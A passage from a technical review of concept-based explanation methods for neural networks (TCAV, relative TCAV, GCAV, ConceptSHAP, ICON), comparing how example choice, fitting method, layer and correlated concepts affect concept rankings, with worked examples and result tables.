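The difference of means reached the maximum score of 0.5 on all three networks. In VGG16, the SVM's CAVs for wings picked up so much noise that many pictures got a negative sensitivity to wings, the part that defines their class.

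The perfect results for ResNet-18 are probably weak evidence that the CAVs are correct. If each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1 at this layer, as in the ResNet-50 for skin lesions, the distance is 0.5 whether or not the CAV is correct. The distance also doesn't reveal errors of sign, because a defining part that scores 0 for its own class still gets the maximum distance.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, compared the methods on photographs of faces. They trained networks to tell blonde hair from other colours, then computed the TCAV score of "necktie" for the non-blonde class, averaged over 30 CAVs:

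| Network and layer | Difference of means | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DenseNet-121, denselayer14 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DenseNet-121, denselayer16 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Inception v3, Mixed_7b | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Inception v3, Mixed_7c | 1.00 | 0.53 |

At Mixed_7c, each CAV scores 0 or 1, so the SVM's average score of 0.53 means that 16 of the 30 CAVs gave a positive sensitivity. An analyst who fitted the CAVs with an SVM would discard neckties as insignificant, while one who used the difference of means would rank them first.

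The steady 1.00 doesn't prove that the network responds to neckties. The people wearing them are probably mostly men, so the difference of means would also include short hair and other features more common in men. Distractors cancel out only if they are equally common in both groups of pictures, and here they almost certainly aren't.

### The layer

An analyst who settles the examples and the fitting method still has to choose a layer. *Explaining Explainability* measures how often layers disagree about the direction of a concept's effect. For each concept and class, it takes the share p of layers with a TCAV score above the average for random CAVs, and computes

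consistency = |2·(p − 0.5)|

With eight layers, the consistency is 1 if they all agree, 0.5 if they split six to two, and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements, small network | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Consistency of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Consistency of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

If the direction at each of the eight layers were random, with both directions equally likely, the mean would be about 0.27, so the layers agree far more often than they would by chance. But in roughly one case in seven on ImageNet, and nearly one in four on Elements, an analyst looking at a single layer could easily get the direction wrong.

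Rankings are probably less consistent than these figures indicate, because the measure does not depend on how far a score is from the random average. Suppose "striped" scores 0.95 in one layer and 0.6 in the next, while "dotted" scores 0.7 and then 0.8. Their order reverses, even though both concepts have a perfect consistency of 1.

Layers can disagree about a concept even when the CAVs are accurate. On Elements, "cross" seemed to support the class "solid red squares" in one layer and oppose it in the next, although CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate in both. In the ResNet-50, "striped" had no clear effect on "tiger" and "leopard" in earlier layers but a strong positive effect near the end, and the CAVs were over 96% accurate throughout.

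### Why two layers can both be right

A step along a CAV in an early layer changes the activations in later layers in a way that depends on the picture. Suppose three pictures give a single ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, inputs of 2, −0.4 and −3. Raising each input by 1 raises the outputs by 1, 0.6 and 0, so no single step after the ReLU matches the step before it for all three pictures. *Explaining Explainability* proves that an exact match for every input requires the layers in between to compute a linear function, possibly with a repeating pattern added. A real network is unlikely to meet this condition.

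The sensitivities at the two layers therefore measure the effects of different changes. Suppose an early layer has one activation for stripes of any kind, and a later layer has activations b1 for stripes on animals and b2 for stripes on fabric. Let the class score for "zebra" be 3·b1 − b2. In a zebra picture, raising the early activation by a small amount raises b1 by the same amount and leaves b2 at zero, so the early sensitivity is 3. If the analyst's examples are mostly striped fabric, the CAV at the later layer might be (0.2, 0.98), which gives a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.98 = −0.38.

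The TCAV score of stripes for the zebra class is 1 at the early layer and 0 at the later one, and both scores are correct. Strengthening the stripes signal in a zebra picture makes the network more confident that the picture shows a zebra, but moving the picture's activations at the later layer towards those of striped fabric makes the network less confident.

Pictures generated to match CAVs at different depths of the ResNet-50 also suggest that the meaning of a concept changes between layers. For "car", the pictures from early layers showed box-like shapes, and those from later layers showed recognisable parts of cars. *Explaining Explainability* recommends testing several layers, which reveals disagreements between them but doesn't resolve them.

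### Using the penultimate layer for the others

Aslam and colleagues propose computing TCAV only at the penultimate layer and using the result for the few layers before it. Each CAV's score at the penultimate layer depends only on the sign of one dot product, so the method needs no images of the class. In their tests, it cut the running time by 13% to 32%.

To check whether the penultimate layer can stand in for the others, they measured agreement as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two layers' TCAV scores. These are the results for ResNet-50, starting with the layer closest to the output:

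| Layer | Faces | Skin lesions | Geometric shapes | ImageNet | ImageNet with an SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| layer4.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| layer4.0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| layer3.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| layer3.4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

All columns except the last use the difference of means. The first row is unsurprising. Only an averaging step separates layer4.2 from the penultimate layer, so with the same examples, the sensitivity to a difference of means is identical at both layers.

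On ImageNet, with stripes as the concept and animals such as zebras and tigers as the classes, agreement falls quickly. An agreement of 0.24 means that the scores differ by 0.76 on average, so the penultimate layer usually gives the opposite result. Aslam and colleagues recommend an SVM for such cases, even though the difference of means was steadier from run to run. There are also exceptions very close to the output, such as DenseNet-121 on faces, where the last layer before the averaging step had an agreement of only 0.20 with the difference of means.

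The method loses too much information to rank concepts well. All concepts with a positive dot product tie at 1, and averaging over many CAVs mostly orders them by how certain their signs are. The method also can't detect a concept that matters for only some of the class's pictures, because its scores don't depend on the pictures. *Explaining Explainability* therefore excludes layers where this happens from its TCAV experiments.

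### Merging the layers

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the CAVs from all tested layers into one. CAVs from different layers have different lengths, so a small network for each layer first compresses them to a common size. A second network makes the compressed CAVs for the same concept more alike and pushes them away from CAVs fitted to random pictures. A third merges them into a single vector. Decoders then convert this vector back into a CAV for each layer, which the analyst uses to compute TCAV scores as usual.

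The table shows the scores of three concepts for the zebra class. Each entry gives the mean over the layers, with the standard deviation between layers in brackets:

| Network | Method | Striped | Zigzagged | Dotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Separate CAVs | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.22) |
| GoogLeNet | Merged CAV | 0.70 (0.04) | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.37 (0.02) |
| ResNet50V2 | Separate CAVs | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.47 (0.06) |
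| ResNet50V2 | Merged CAV | 0.60 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.05) |
| MobileNetV2 | Separate CAVs | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.48 (0.13) |
| MobileNetV2 | Merged CAV | 0.60 (0.02) | 0.63 (0.03) | 0.41 (0.02) |

The merged scores vary much less between layers in GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2. They are also harder to manipulate. He and colleagues altered the "dotted" example pictures so that their activations in one GoogLeNet layer moved towards those of "striped". The ordinary TCAV score for "dotted" at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, and the merged score from 0.38 to 0.49.

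The merging network's training penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores, and this penalty has three times the weight of the term that keeps the merged CAV close to the originals. The network will therefore tend to produce similar scores across layers whether or not the layers really agree, so the smaller spread isn't evidence that the merged scores are more accurate.

He and colleagues judge the results mainly by whether they look sensible, which for zebras means a high score for "striped" and low scores for "zigzagged" and "dotted". GoogLeNet fits this expectation, but the merged scores for "striped" and "zigzagged" are tied in ResNet50V2, and "zigzagged" ranks first in MobileNetV2. Merging makes the MobileNetV2 ranking look more certain, because the gap between the two concepts only grows from 0.02 to 0.03 while their standard deviations shrink from 0.15 to 0.02 and from 0.10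 to 0.03. Merging also removes differences between layers. If a network responded to stripes as a texture in its early layers but not to striped animals in its later ones, the merged scores would tend to hide this difference, which separate scores could reveal.

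## What happens to a ranking when concepts are correlated?

A ranking can be consistent across example sets, fitting methods and layers and still credit a concept that the network ignores. This happens when the ignored concept's CAV overlaps with the CAV of a concept the network uses.

In a simplified version of the toy layer, the class score for "zebra" depends on stripes alone. Stripes raise only a1, savannah raises only a2, and h = a1, so the gradient is (1, 0) for every picture. The CAV for stripes is (1, 0), which gives a sensitivity of 1·1 + 0·0 = 1. The CAV for savannah should be (0, 1), but if it comes out as (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity to savannah is 1·0.6 + 0·0.8 = 0.6. Both sensitivities are positive for every picture, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.0, although savannah has no effect on the class score.

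When the gradient points along the used concept's CAV, as it does here, the ignored concept's sensitivity equals the used concept's sensitivity multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two CAVs. Even a cosine similarity of 0.01 would give savannah a TCAV score of 1.0, as long as the CAV stayed steady from run to run.

The mean sensitivity still ranks stripes first, but other magnitude scores may not. Suppose the zebra pictures' positions have a standard deviation of 1 along the stripes CAV and 3 along the savannah CAV. Multiplying each mean sensitivity by the standard deviation gives 1 for stripes and 1.8 for savannah, which ranks savannah first.

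### Overlap from the examples and overlap in the network

The example pictures alone can cause the overlap, as they did when the examples of stripes also showed a lot of grass. Suppose stripes raise a1 by 4 and savannah raises a2 by 4. If 75% of the savannah examples also show a striped animal and none of the reference pictures do, the difference of means is (3, 4), which normalizes to the CAV of (0.6, 0.8).

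The overlap can also be in the network itself. If savannahs and zebras usually appeared together in the training data, an empty savannah might raise a1 by 3 and a2 by 4. The CAV would then be (0.6, 0.8) even with perfect examples. The score would reflect a real effect, because adding a savannah to a picture would raise the class score by 3. But it wouldn't show that savannah adds anything to the class score separately from the activation for stripes.

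An analyst can tell these cases apart by refitting the savannah CAV with stripes equally common in both groups of pictures. If the overlap disappears, it came from the examples.

*Explaining Explainability* calls a CAV entangled with a second concept if its dot product with the activations is larger for every picture that contains the second concept than for every picture that doesn't. The paper tests the consequences with three versions of the Elements dataset, training one network on each:

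| Version | Link between "red" and "triangle" | Cosine similarity of their CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Not positive |
| 2 | Every red object is a triangle | Slightly positive |
| 3 | Red and triangle always occur together | Almost as high as between refitted CAVs for one concept |

The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles. In the first network, only those two concepts had high TCAV scores in several layers, but in the second, "red" also scored high.

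The paper concludes that the score for "red" is misleading, because the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. This suggests that the network doesn't need red, but it could still give a red striped triangle a higher class score than a blue one, since red is a reliable sign of a triangle in the second version of the dataset. Recolouring the triangles and measuring the class score would be a better check. The source of the overlap is also unclear. If the examples of "red" came from the second version, every red object in them was a triangle.

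Concepts that exclude each other can have CAVs that point in partly opposite directions. Each object in Elements has one colour, and the CAV for "red" often had a negative cosine similarity with those for "green" and "blue". The "red" CAV therefore also represents "not green and not blue", so "red" could get a low score for a class just because the class depends on green.

A simple remedy is to subtract the overlap, but the result depends on which CAV the analyst corrects. Subtracting the stripes part from the savannah CAV gives (0, 0.8), with a sensitivity of 0. Subtracting the savannah part from the stripes CAV instead gives (0.64, −0.48), with a sensitivity of 0.64, and leaves savannah's sensitivity at 0.6. The CAVs alone don't show which correction is right. Relative TCAV avoids the choice by training a single CAV to separate the two concepts' pictures.

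### Changing the concept in the picture

The most direct solution is to change the concept in the input itself, as in the tests with coloured bars. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect this way:

effect = E[f | do(concept present)] − E[f | do(concept absent)]

Here f is the model's output and E is the average over pictures. The "do" means adding the concept to every picture or removing it from every picture, instead of sorting the pictures by whether they already contain it.

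Their example is a network that recognises bicycles in a dataset where cars and bicycles often appear together, with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose half of the pictures contain a car, and bicycles appear in 90% of the pictures with cars and 10% of those without. If the network detects bicycles perfectly and ignores cars, its average output is 0.9 for pictures with cars and 0.1 for the rest. The two groups differ by 0.8, but editing the cars out of the pictures does not change the network's output, so the causal concept effect is 0.

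TCAV can make the same mistake as the simple comparison. In one test with coloured bars, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical ones were red. The network learned to ignore colour, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

The researchers also pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers and trained networks to tell the two rooms apart. They chose these classes because the two are easy to confuse. With more distinct classes, the networks ignored the object.

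| Share of pictures with the object (bathroom, shower) | True effect | Effect estimated from generated pictures | Simple comparison | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 99%, 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 95%, 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

TCAV puts the four networks in the right order, but this ranking compares one concept across networks, not several concepts within one network.

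For most real photographs, nobody can produce an exact copy with one concept changed. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder to generate pictures from a class label, a concept label and a list of random numbers. Changing only the concept label gives a pair of pictures that should differ only in that concept. These pairs produced the estimates in the third column. A second version starts from a real picture and redraws it with the concept changed, so it can explain individual pictures. It was less accurate, and for the last network in the table its estimate was 0.35 instead of 0.69.

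The generative model can learn the same correlations as the network it is used to test. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, it may draw a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking the model with a dummy concept unrelated to the pictures. In their test with coloured digits, the dummy concept's estimated effect was 0.003, close to the correct value of 0. They caution that passing this check doesn't prove the other estimates right.

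The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails for concepts that exclude each other. Effects are in units of the model's output, which makes concepts easy to compare, but they also depend on the size of the change. For example, "dog" may rank above "backpack" only because the pasted dog covers more of the picture than the pasted backpack.

### Sharing credit with ConceptSHAP

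ConceptSHAP leaves the pictures alone and divides the credit among the concepts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, first measure how much of a network's accuracy a set of concepts can reproduce. They reduce each picture's activations to its dot products with the concept vectors, setting small values to zero. They then train a small network to rebuild the activations from these numbers and run the rest of the original network on the result. The completeness score of a set of concepts is

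η = (accuracy with the rebuilt activations − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy. (This is different from the completeness of integrated gradients.)

ConceptSHAP then divides the score among m concepts with the Shapley formula:

score of concept i = sum over all sets S without i of [ (m − |S| − 1)! · |S|! / m! ] · [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

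|S| is the number of concepts in S. The last bracket is the gain from adding concept i to S, and the factor in front averages this gain over all orders in which the concepts can be added, as in SHAP. With two concepts, the result is the average of the gain from adding the concept first and the gain from adding it second.

Suppose a network recognises zebras perfectly by their stripes. Half of the pictures show zebras, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Savannah appears in 80% of the zebra pictures and 20% of the others, so using savannah alone to identify zebras would give 80% accuracy.

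| Concepts in the set | Accuracy | η |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 |
| Stripes | 100% | 1.0 |
| Savannah | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both | 100% | 1.0 |

Adding stripes first gains 1.0 and adding them second gains 0.4, so stripes score the average, 0.7. Adding savannah first gains 0.6 and adding it second gains 0, so savannah scores 0.3. The ranking is right, but savannah still gets 30% of the credit even though the model ignores it. This would happen even if the two CAVs were perpendicular, because the credit comes from the correlation between savannah and zebras in the data.

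Testing a near-duplicate of a concept can change the ranking too. Suppose stripes contribute 0.6 to the completeness score and the mane contributes 0.4. If the analyst adds "striped fur", which carries the same information as "stripes", the two each get 0.3 of the 0.6, and the mane ranks first even though the network hasn't changed.

ConceptSHAP handles some interactions that TCAV misses. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a class that depends on whether an odd number of concepts is present. With two concepts, neither is useful alone, but together they give a completeness score of 1, so ConceptSHAP gives each 0.5. Each concept raises the class score in half of the pictures and lowers it in the other half, so TCAV would also tend to score both near 0.5.

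A version for single classes measures accuracy only on pictures from that class. Both versions measure accuracy against the true labels, so ConceptSHAP measures how useful a concept is for recovering correct answers, which can differ from how strongly the concept affects the output. Yeh and colleagues showed this difference with a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They extracted four concepts from the network, then added phrases typical of each concept to the end of every test review. The average output before the additions was 0.516.

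| Frequent words in the concept | ConceptSHAP | Average output after adding phrases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "worst", "awful" | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| "not", "too" | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| "like", "love" | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| "excellent", "perfectly" | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

The second concept has the highest ConceptSHAP score, but the first changes the output almost three times as much. The two measures also rank the two positive concepts in opposite orders. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews that the first one misses. If so, both rankings are correct, but they measure different things.

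Each set of concepts needs its own completeness score, and the number of sets doubles with every added concept. The researchers found 53 concepts in a network for recognising animals, which form about 9 quadrillion sets. With that many concepts, an analyst can only estimate the scores from a sample.

### Dividing a layer's variance with ICON

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that scoring concepts one at a time is the root of the problem. Their method considers all the concepts together, along with the outcome that the model is trained to predict, and calculates how much of the variance in a layer's activations belongs to each. It works as follows:

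1. Rescale every activation, every concept and the outcome to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract this pair from the data and repeat until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. Statisticians call this step partial least squares.
3. For each pair, order the concepts by the size of their weights and add them in that order to a regression that predicts the pair's activation sum. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the concepts before it did not explain.
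4. Multiply each concept's credit by the pair's share of the layer's variance, and add up the results over all pairs.

The concepts' shares, the outcome's share and an unexplained remainder add up to 1. A large remainder may mean that important concepts are missing or that the layer encodes them nonlinearly.

Step 3 assigns any variance two concepts share to the one with the larger weight. Suppose stripes and savannah each on their own explain 50% of the variance in a pair's activation sum, and together explain 55%. If stripes have a slightly larger weight, they get 50% and savannah gets 5%, with the shares reversed if savannah's weight is slightly larger. A small change in the sample can therefore reverse the ranking, whereas Shapley values would give each concept 27.5%. Rane and colleagues chose the Step 3 rule to reduce false positives, but it can also hide a concept the model uses.

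The researchers tested ICON on ToyBrains, a program that draws pictures of simple shapes from known causes. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the pictures and 85 did not, although 60 of those 85 were correlated with one that did. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 pictures and 30 concepts per network. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that comes from changing the concept. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means complete disagreement.

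| Layer | ICON | Best of seven alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output score | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The alternatives to ICON included TCAV scores, the accuracy of linear classifiers and several standard regression measures. ICON was better mainly because correlations between concepts affected it less. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance of the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear classifiers, but by at most 1.2 with ICON. ICON's advantage is largest when data are scarce. With 5,000 pictures, the error of the best alternative at the last hidden layer was close to ICON's.

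The test favours ICON because it defines the ground truth as a share of variance, which is what ICON estimates. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that TCAV scores and classifier accuracy are on other scales, which adds to the error of both measures.

A larger problem is that ICON doesn't use the gradient. Like a classifier's accuracy, it measures what a layer encodes, not what the output depends on. In the second-to-last hidden layer, 13 concepts visible in the pictures but irrelevant to the outcome held between 72% and 84% of the "true" importance. At the output, their share was only 1% to 2%. Even a perfect result at the earlier layer would therefore attribute most of the importance to concepts that hardly affect the prediction, so Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept through several layers up to the output.

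### A model that never saw the artifact

The same team tested ICON on networks that diagnose skin lesions. They removed all photographs with a visible microscope lens from the data and trained a network on the rest. They added an artificial lens to between 10% and 90% of the melanoma pictures in the test data. This raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94 without changing the network.

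In the last two layers, ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the total importance across all concepts and classes. With linear classifiers, the lens's share rose to as much as 12% as the correlation increased. The lens's TCAV scores stayed high but fluctuated, whether the CAVs came from a classifier or a difference of means.

ICON detected the lens in networks that had learned to use it. As the share of melanoma training pictures with a lens rose from 0% to 90%, the lens's importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%, and the part of the networks' accuracy that depended on the lens rose to 7.0 percentage points.

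These results are encouraging but incomplete. A network that never saw a lens in training can't have learned to rely on it, but its output may still change when a dark ring appears around a lesion, and this could explain some of the high TCAV scores. Adding the lens to pictures one at a time and measuring this network's output would test that explanation.

The second gap is that the test with networks that used the lens had a correlation of only 0.30 between lens and melanoma. At a correlation of 0.94, ICON might assign most of the shared variance to "melanoma" and fail to detect that the network uses the lens.

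Rane and colleagues made a more independent check in a study of brain scans. ICON indicated that a network for detecting binge drinkers relied mainly on sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, where guessing would give 50%. ICON only finds associations, and they recommend confirming its results with tests like this one.

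### Rankings tested on rewritten texts

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations rank concepts correctly within one language model. They specified how concepts such as age, education and work experience influence one another, then had GPT-4o write texts with chosen values for each concept. The three datasets contain nurse interviews, symptom descriptions and job applicants' personal statements.

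To measure a concept's effect, they changed its value, updated the concepts that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same outline and the same background details about the writer. They then compared the tested model's predictions for the two texts. This comparison includes indirect effects, unlike the causal concept effect as Goyal and colleagues measured it. If a nurse's gender influences which department the nurse works in, changing the gender can change the department too.

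One of the methods they tested fits CAVs as TCAV does and scores them with ConceptSHAP. The table shows the share of concept pairs this method ordered correctly, averaged over three models. A random order would average 0.5. The last column shows the best overall method, which finds existing texts that are similar to the original but have the new value of the concept, and compares the model's predictions for them with its prediction for the original.

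| Dataset | CAVs with ConceptSHAP | Matching similar texts, same three models |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence against nurses | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Diseases | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Job applicants | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Across all five models in the study, matching scored 0.86, 0.88 and 0.78. The ConceptSHAP rankings were no better than random. They may not be reliably worse than random either, because each covers only seven or eight concepts, and a single random ranking of that length often scores 0.35 or 0.65.

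An earlier benchmark, *CEBaB*, tested methods including TCAV and ConceptSHAP on restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one concept. Most of the methods could not beat a simple baseline.

*LIBERTy* did not rank concepts by TCAV score or mean sensitivity, so its poor result could come from the CAVs or from how ConceptSHAP scores them. The result therefore doesn't show that CAVs fail in language models. As with the film reviews, part of the mismatch may come from ConceptSHAP's focus on recovering the correct labels.

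## How should concepts be compared within one model?

An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter more than a mane to the class "zebra" usually computes a TCAV score for each concept and compares the two. But each score is based on contrasting one concept with random pictures, not with the other concept. In the original TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues also proposed relative TCAV, which contrasts the concepts directly.

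### Relative TCAV

For relative TCAV, the analyst fits a CAV with pictures of one concept as the concept examples and pictures of another as the reference examples, and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. If the concepts are stripes and manes, the CAV points from the activations of maned animals towards those of striped ones. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the model's zebra score.

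Kim and colleagues suggest relative CAVs for related concepts such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs overlap. Both sets of pictures show heads, so the heads mostly cancel out and the relative CAV represents the difference in colour. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) uses only relative vectors because a flat boundary is more likely to separate two distinct concepts than to separate one concept from everything else.

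When comparing three or more concepts, Kim and colleagues use examples of all the other concepts as the reference for each one. For stripes, for example, the reference includes dotted and meshed pictures. Many of the scores in their paper are relative in this way, including those for "striped" in the zebra class. A high score means that the model's zebra prediction is sensitive to stripes relative to the other textures tested, so adding another texture could change the score.

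If the CAVs are differences of means, relative TCAV has a simple interpretation. Let r be the mean activations of the random pictures. Then

(mean of stripes) − (mean of mane) = [(mean of stripes) − r] − [(mean of mane) − r]

Because the random pictures cancel out, the relative sensitivity is the sensitivity to stripes minus the sensitivity to mane, provided neither CAV has been rescaled to length 1. The relative TCAV score is the fraction of pictures for which the sensitivity to stripes is larger than the sensitivity to mane.

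Computing a relative TCAV score differs from subtracting one ordinary TCAV score from another. In the toy layer, a step from the reference mean to the concept mean raises the class score by 8 for stripes and by 3 for grass. The ordinary scores are both 1.0, so their difference is 0. But the relative sensitivity is 8 − 3 = 5 for every picture, so stripes have a relative score of 1.0 over grass.

The two comparisons can favour different concepts. Suppose stripes have a sensitivity of +0.1 in all ten pictures, while the mane has +5 in nine and −0.2 in the tenth. The ordinary score is 1.0 for stripes and 0.9 for the mane. But the relative score of stripes over mane is only 0.1, because the mane has the larger sensitivity in nine of the ten pictures.

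A relative score doesn't show whether either concept supports the class. If one concept has a sensitivity of −1 in every picture and another has −3, the first gets a relative score of 1.0 although both lower the class score. Analysts should therefore report the ordinary scores too.

### Ranking by pairwise wins

To rank many concepts, an analyst can compare every pair and count how many comparisons each concept wins. De la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues (2026) did this in *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI*. They trained networks on drone images of French farmland to predict whether two groups of insects, stoneflies and caddisflies, were present. Their 15 concepts were landscape elements such as woodland, wetland and wheat, each with 20 to 50 example images.

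For the ranking, they used a ResNet-50 and computed a relative CAV for each pair as the difference between the two concepts' mean activations. The concept with the higher relative score won the pair. The table compares some of the resulting ranks with the ordinary TCAV scores from the same network:

| Concept | Stoneflies, TCAV score | Stoneflies, rank | Caddisflies, TCAV score | Caddisflies, rank |
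|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodland | 0.90 | 1 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Wetland | 0.90 | 2 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Hedgerow | 0.90 | 5 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Building | 0.10 | 10 | 0.65 | 7 |
| Surface water | 0.10 | 12 | 0.97 | 8 |
| Organic crop | 0.10 | 9 | 0.35 | 10 |
| Conventional crop | 0.10 | 13 | 0.35 | 13 |

The pairwise ranking separates concepts with the same ordinary TCAV score. The top five concepts for stoneflies all have an ordinary score of 0.90. For caddisflies, surface water has the highest ordinary score but is eighth in the pairwise ranking, probably because its sensitivities are positive but small. When de la Brosse and colleagues counted only sensitivities above 0.05, surface water's score fell from 0.97 to 0.00, while the scores for woodland and wetland stayed at 0.65.

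They took this threshold from Martin's method but did not use it for their main results. They called a concept's influence ambiguous if its scores for "present" and "absent" were both above 0.5 or both below. This happened in 27 of 75 cases with the threshold and 12 without it. They concluded that the threshold discards weak signals that matter biologically.

This is weak evidence against the threshold. A threshold can only lower scores, so it tends to push both classes below 0.5 whether or not the lost signals were meaningful. De la Brosse and colleagues also scale both the gradient and the CAV to length 1, which makes each sensitivity the cosine of the angle between them. The threshold therefore excludes images based on this angle, regardless of how strongly the class score responds.

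The ordinary scores are also puzzling, because only an averaging step and a weighted sum seem to follow the layer used, so each run should give a score of 0 or 1. Yet the score for woodland averaged 0.90 over 500 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.00. The software may have differentiated the score of whichever class the network predicted for each image. The sensitivity would then change sign for misclassified images, and 0.90 would be the share of stonefly images that the network classified correctly. This is a guess, but it would explain why so many concepts score exactly 0.90 or 0.10. It would not change which concept in each pair scores higher, as long as the network classifies most of the images correctly.

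### Cycles and narrow wins

Pairwise wins don't always produce a ranking. Suppose the zebra pictures fall into three equal groups with these sensitivities:

| | Stripes | Mane | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second group | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third group | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Stripes rank above the mane in the first and third groups, the mane ranks above grass in the first and second, and grass ranks above stripes in the second and third. Each concept has a relative score of 0.67 in one comparison and loses another, so no concept ranks first overall. This can also happen in elections, when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

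If the gradient is the same for every picture, difference-of-means CAVs can't produce a cycle, because the concepts have the same order in every picture. CAVs from classifiers still can, because the analyst fits a separate classifier for each pair and the three directions may be inconsistent.

Counting wins also doesn't show how large each lead is. A relative score of 0.51 counts as a win, as does 1.00. Even a score of 1.00 may reflect a tiny lead, such as sensitivities of 4.00 and 3.99 in every picture. In the landscape study, organic crops rank above conventional ones for both insects, and de la Brosse and colleagues take this as support for the idea that organic farming is better for biodiversity. But the ranks have no intervals, so the difference could come from the choice of example images.

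### Decisions to make before scoring

A more defensible comparison estimates the difference between each pair of concepts and how uncertain that difference is. The analyst has to choose between sensitivity and contribution before seeing the results, because the two can rank concepts in opposite orders and someone who chooses afterward can pick the more convenient ranking. Comparing the sizes of sensitivities also requires choosing a unit.

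The analyst should compare all concepts at the same layer and choose that layer in advance. CAV accuracy may not help with this choice. In the melanoma classifier from *Explaining Explainability*, a ruler in the photograph seemed to count towards melanoma at one layer and against it at another, although the accuracy of the CAVs differed by less than 1%. The analyst should avoid layers after which the network is linear, because the difference between two TCAV scores in a single run can only be −1, 0 or 1 there. Repeating the comparison at another suitable layer shows whether the ranking of the concepts depends on the layer.

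All concepts should also be tested with the same class inputs and reference examples. Otherwise, one concept might score higher only because its zebra pictures were easier or its reference pictures contained less of the concept.

Each concept should have the same number of examples, because adding examples moves a TCAV score away from 0.5 even if the concept's effect stays the same. In the landscape study, surface water had 20 examples and woodland had 50. Using 20 for both would have made the comparison fairer but less precise.

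Schnoor and colleagues consider it natural to use as many reference examples as concept examples. They warn that a large imbalance can make a classifier's accuracy misleading. For example, with 50 concept pictures and 950 reference pictures, a classifier that never detects the concept is right 95% of the time.

Before scoring a concept, the analyst should check that its CAV can detect the concept in pictures not used to fit it. Kim and colleagues used a test set a third the size of the training set, and *Explaining Explainability* focuses on CAVs with at least 90% accuracy. If a CAV fails, the analyst should report the concept as untested instead of ranking it last, because the network may use the concept in a way the CAV doesn't capture.

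The cosine similarities between CAVs are also worth checking. If two CAVs are very similar, the analyst may need new examples or a joint method such as ICON or ConceptSHAP.

### Why hundreds of reruns can mislead

The usual reruns change only the reference examples, so a t-test on their scores doesn't show whether the difference between two concepts would persist with other pictures of stripes or zebras.

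Suppose stripes average 0.70 and the mane 0.69, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.10 from run to run. The standard error of the average difference is 0.10/√s, where s is the number of runs:

| Runs | Standard error | Difference / standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 0.0045 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.0014 | 7.1 |

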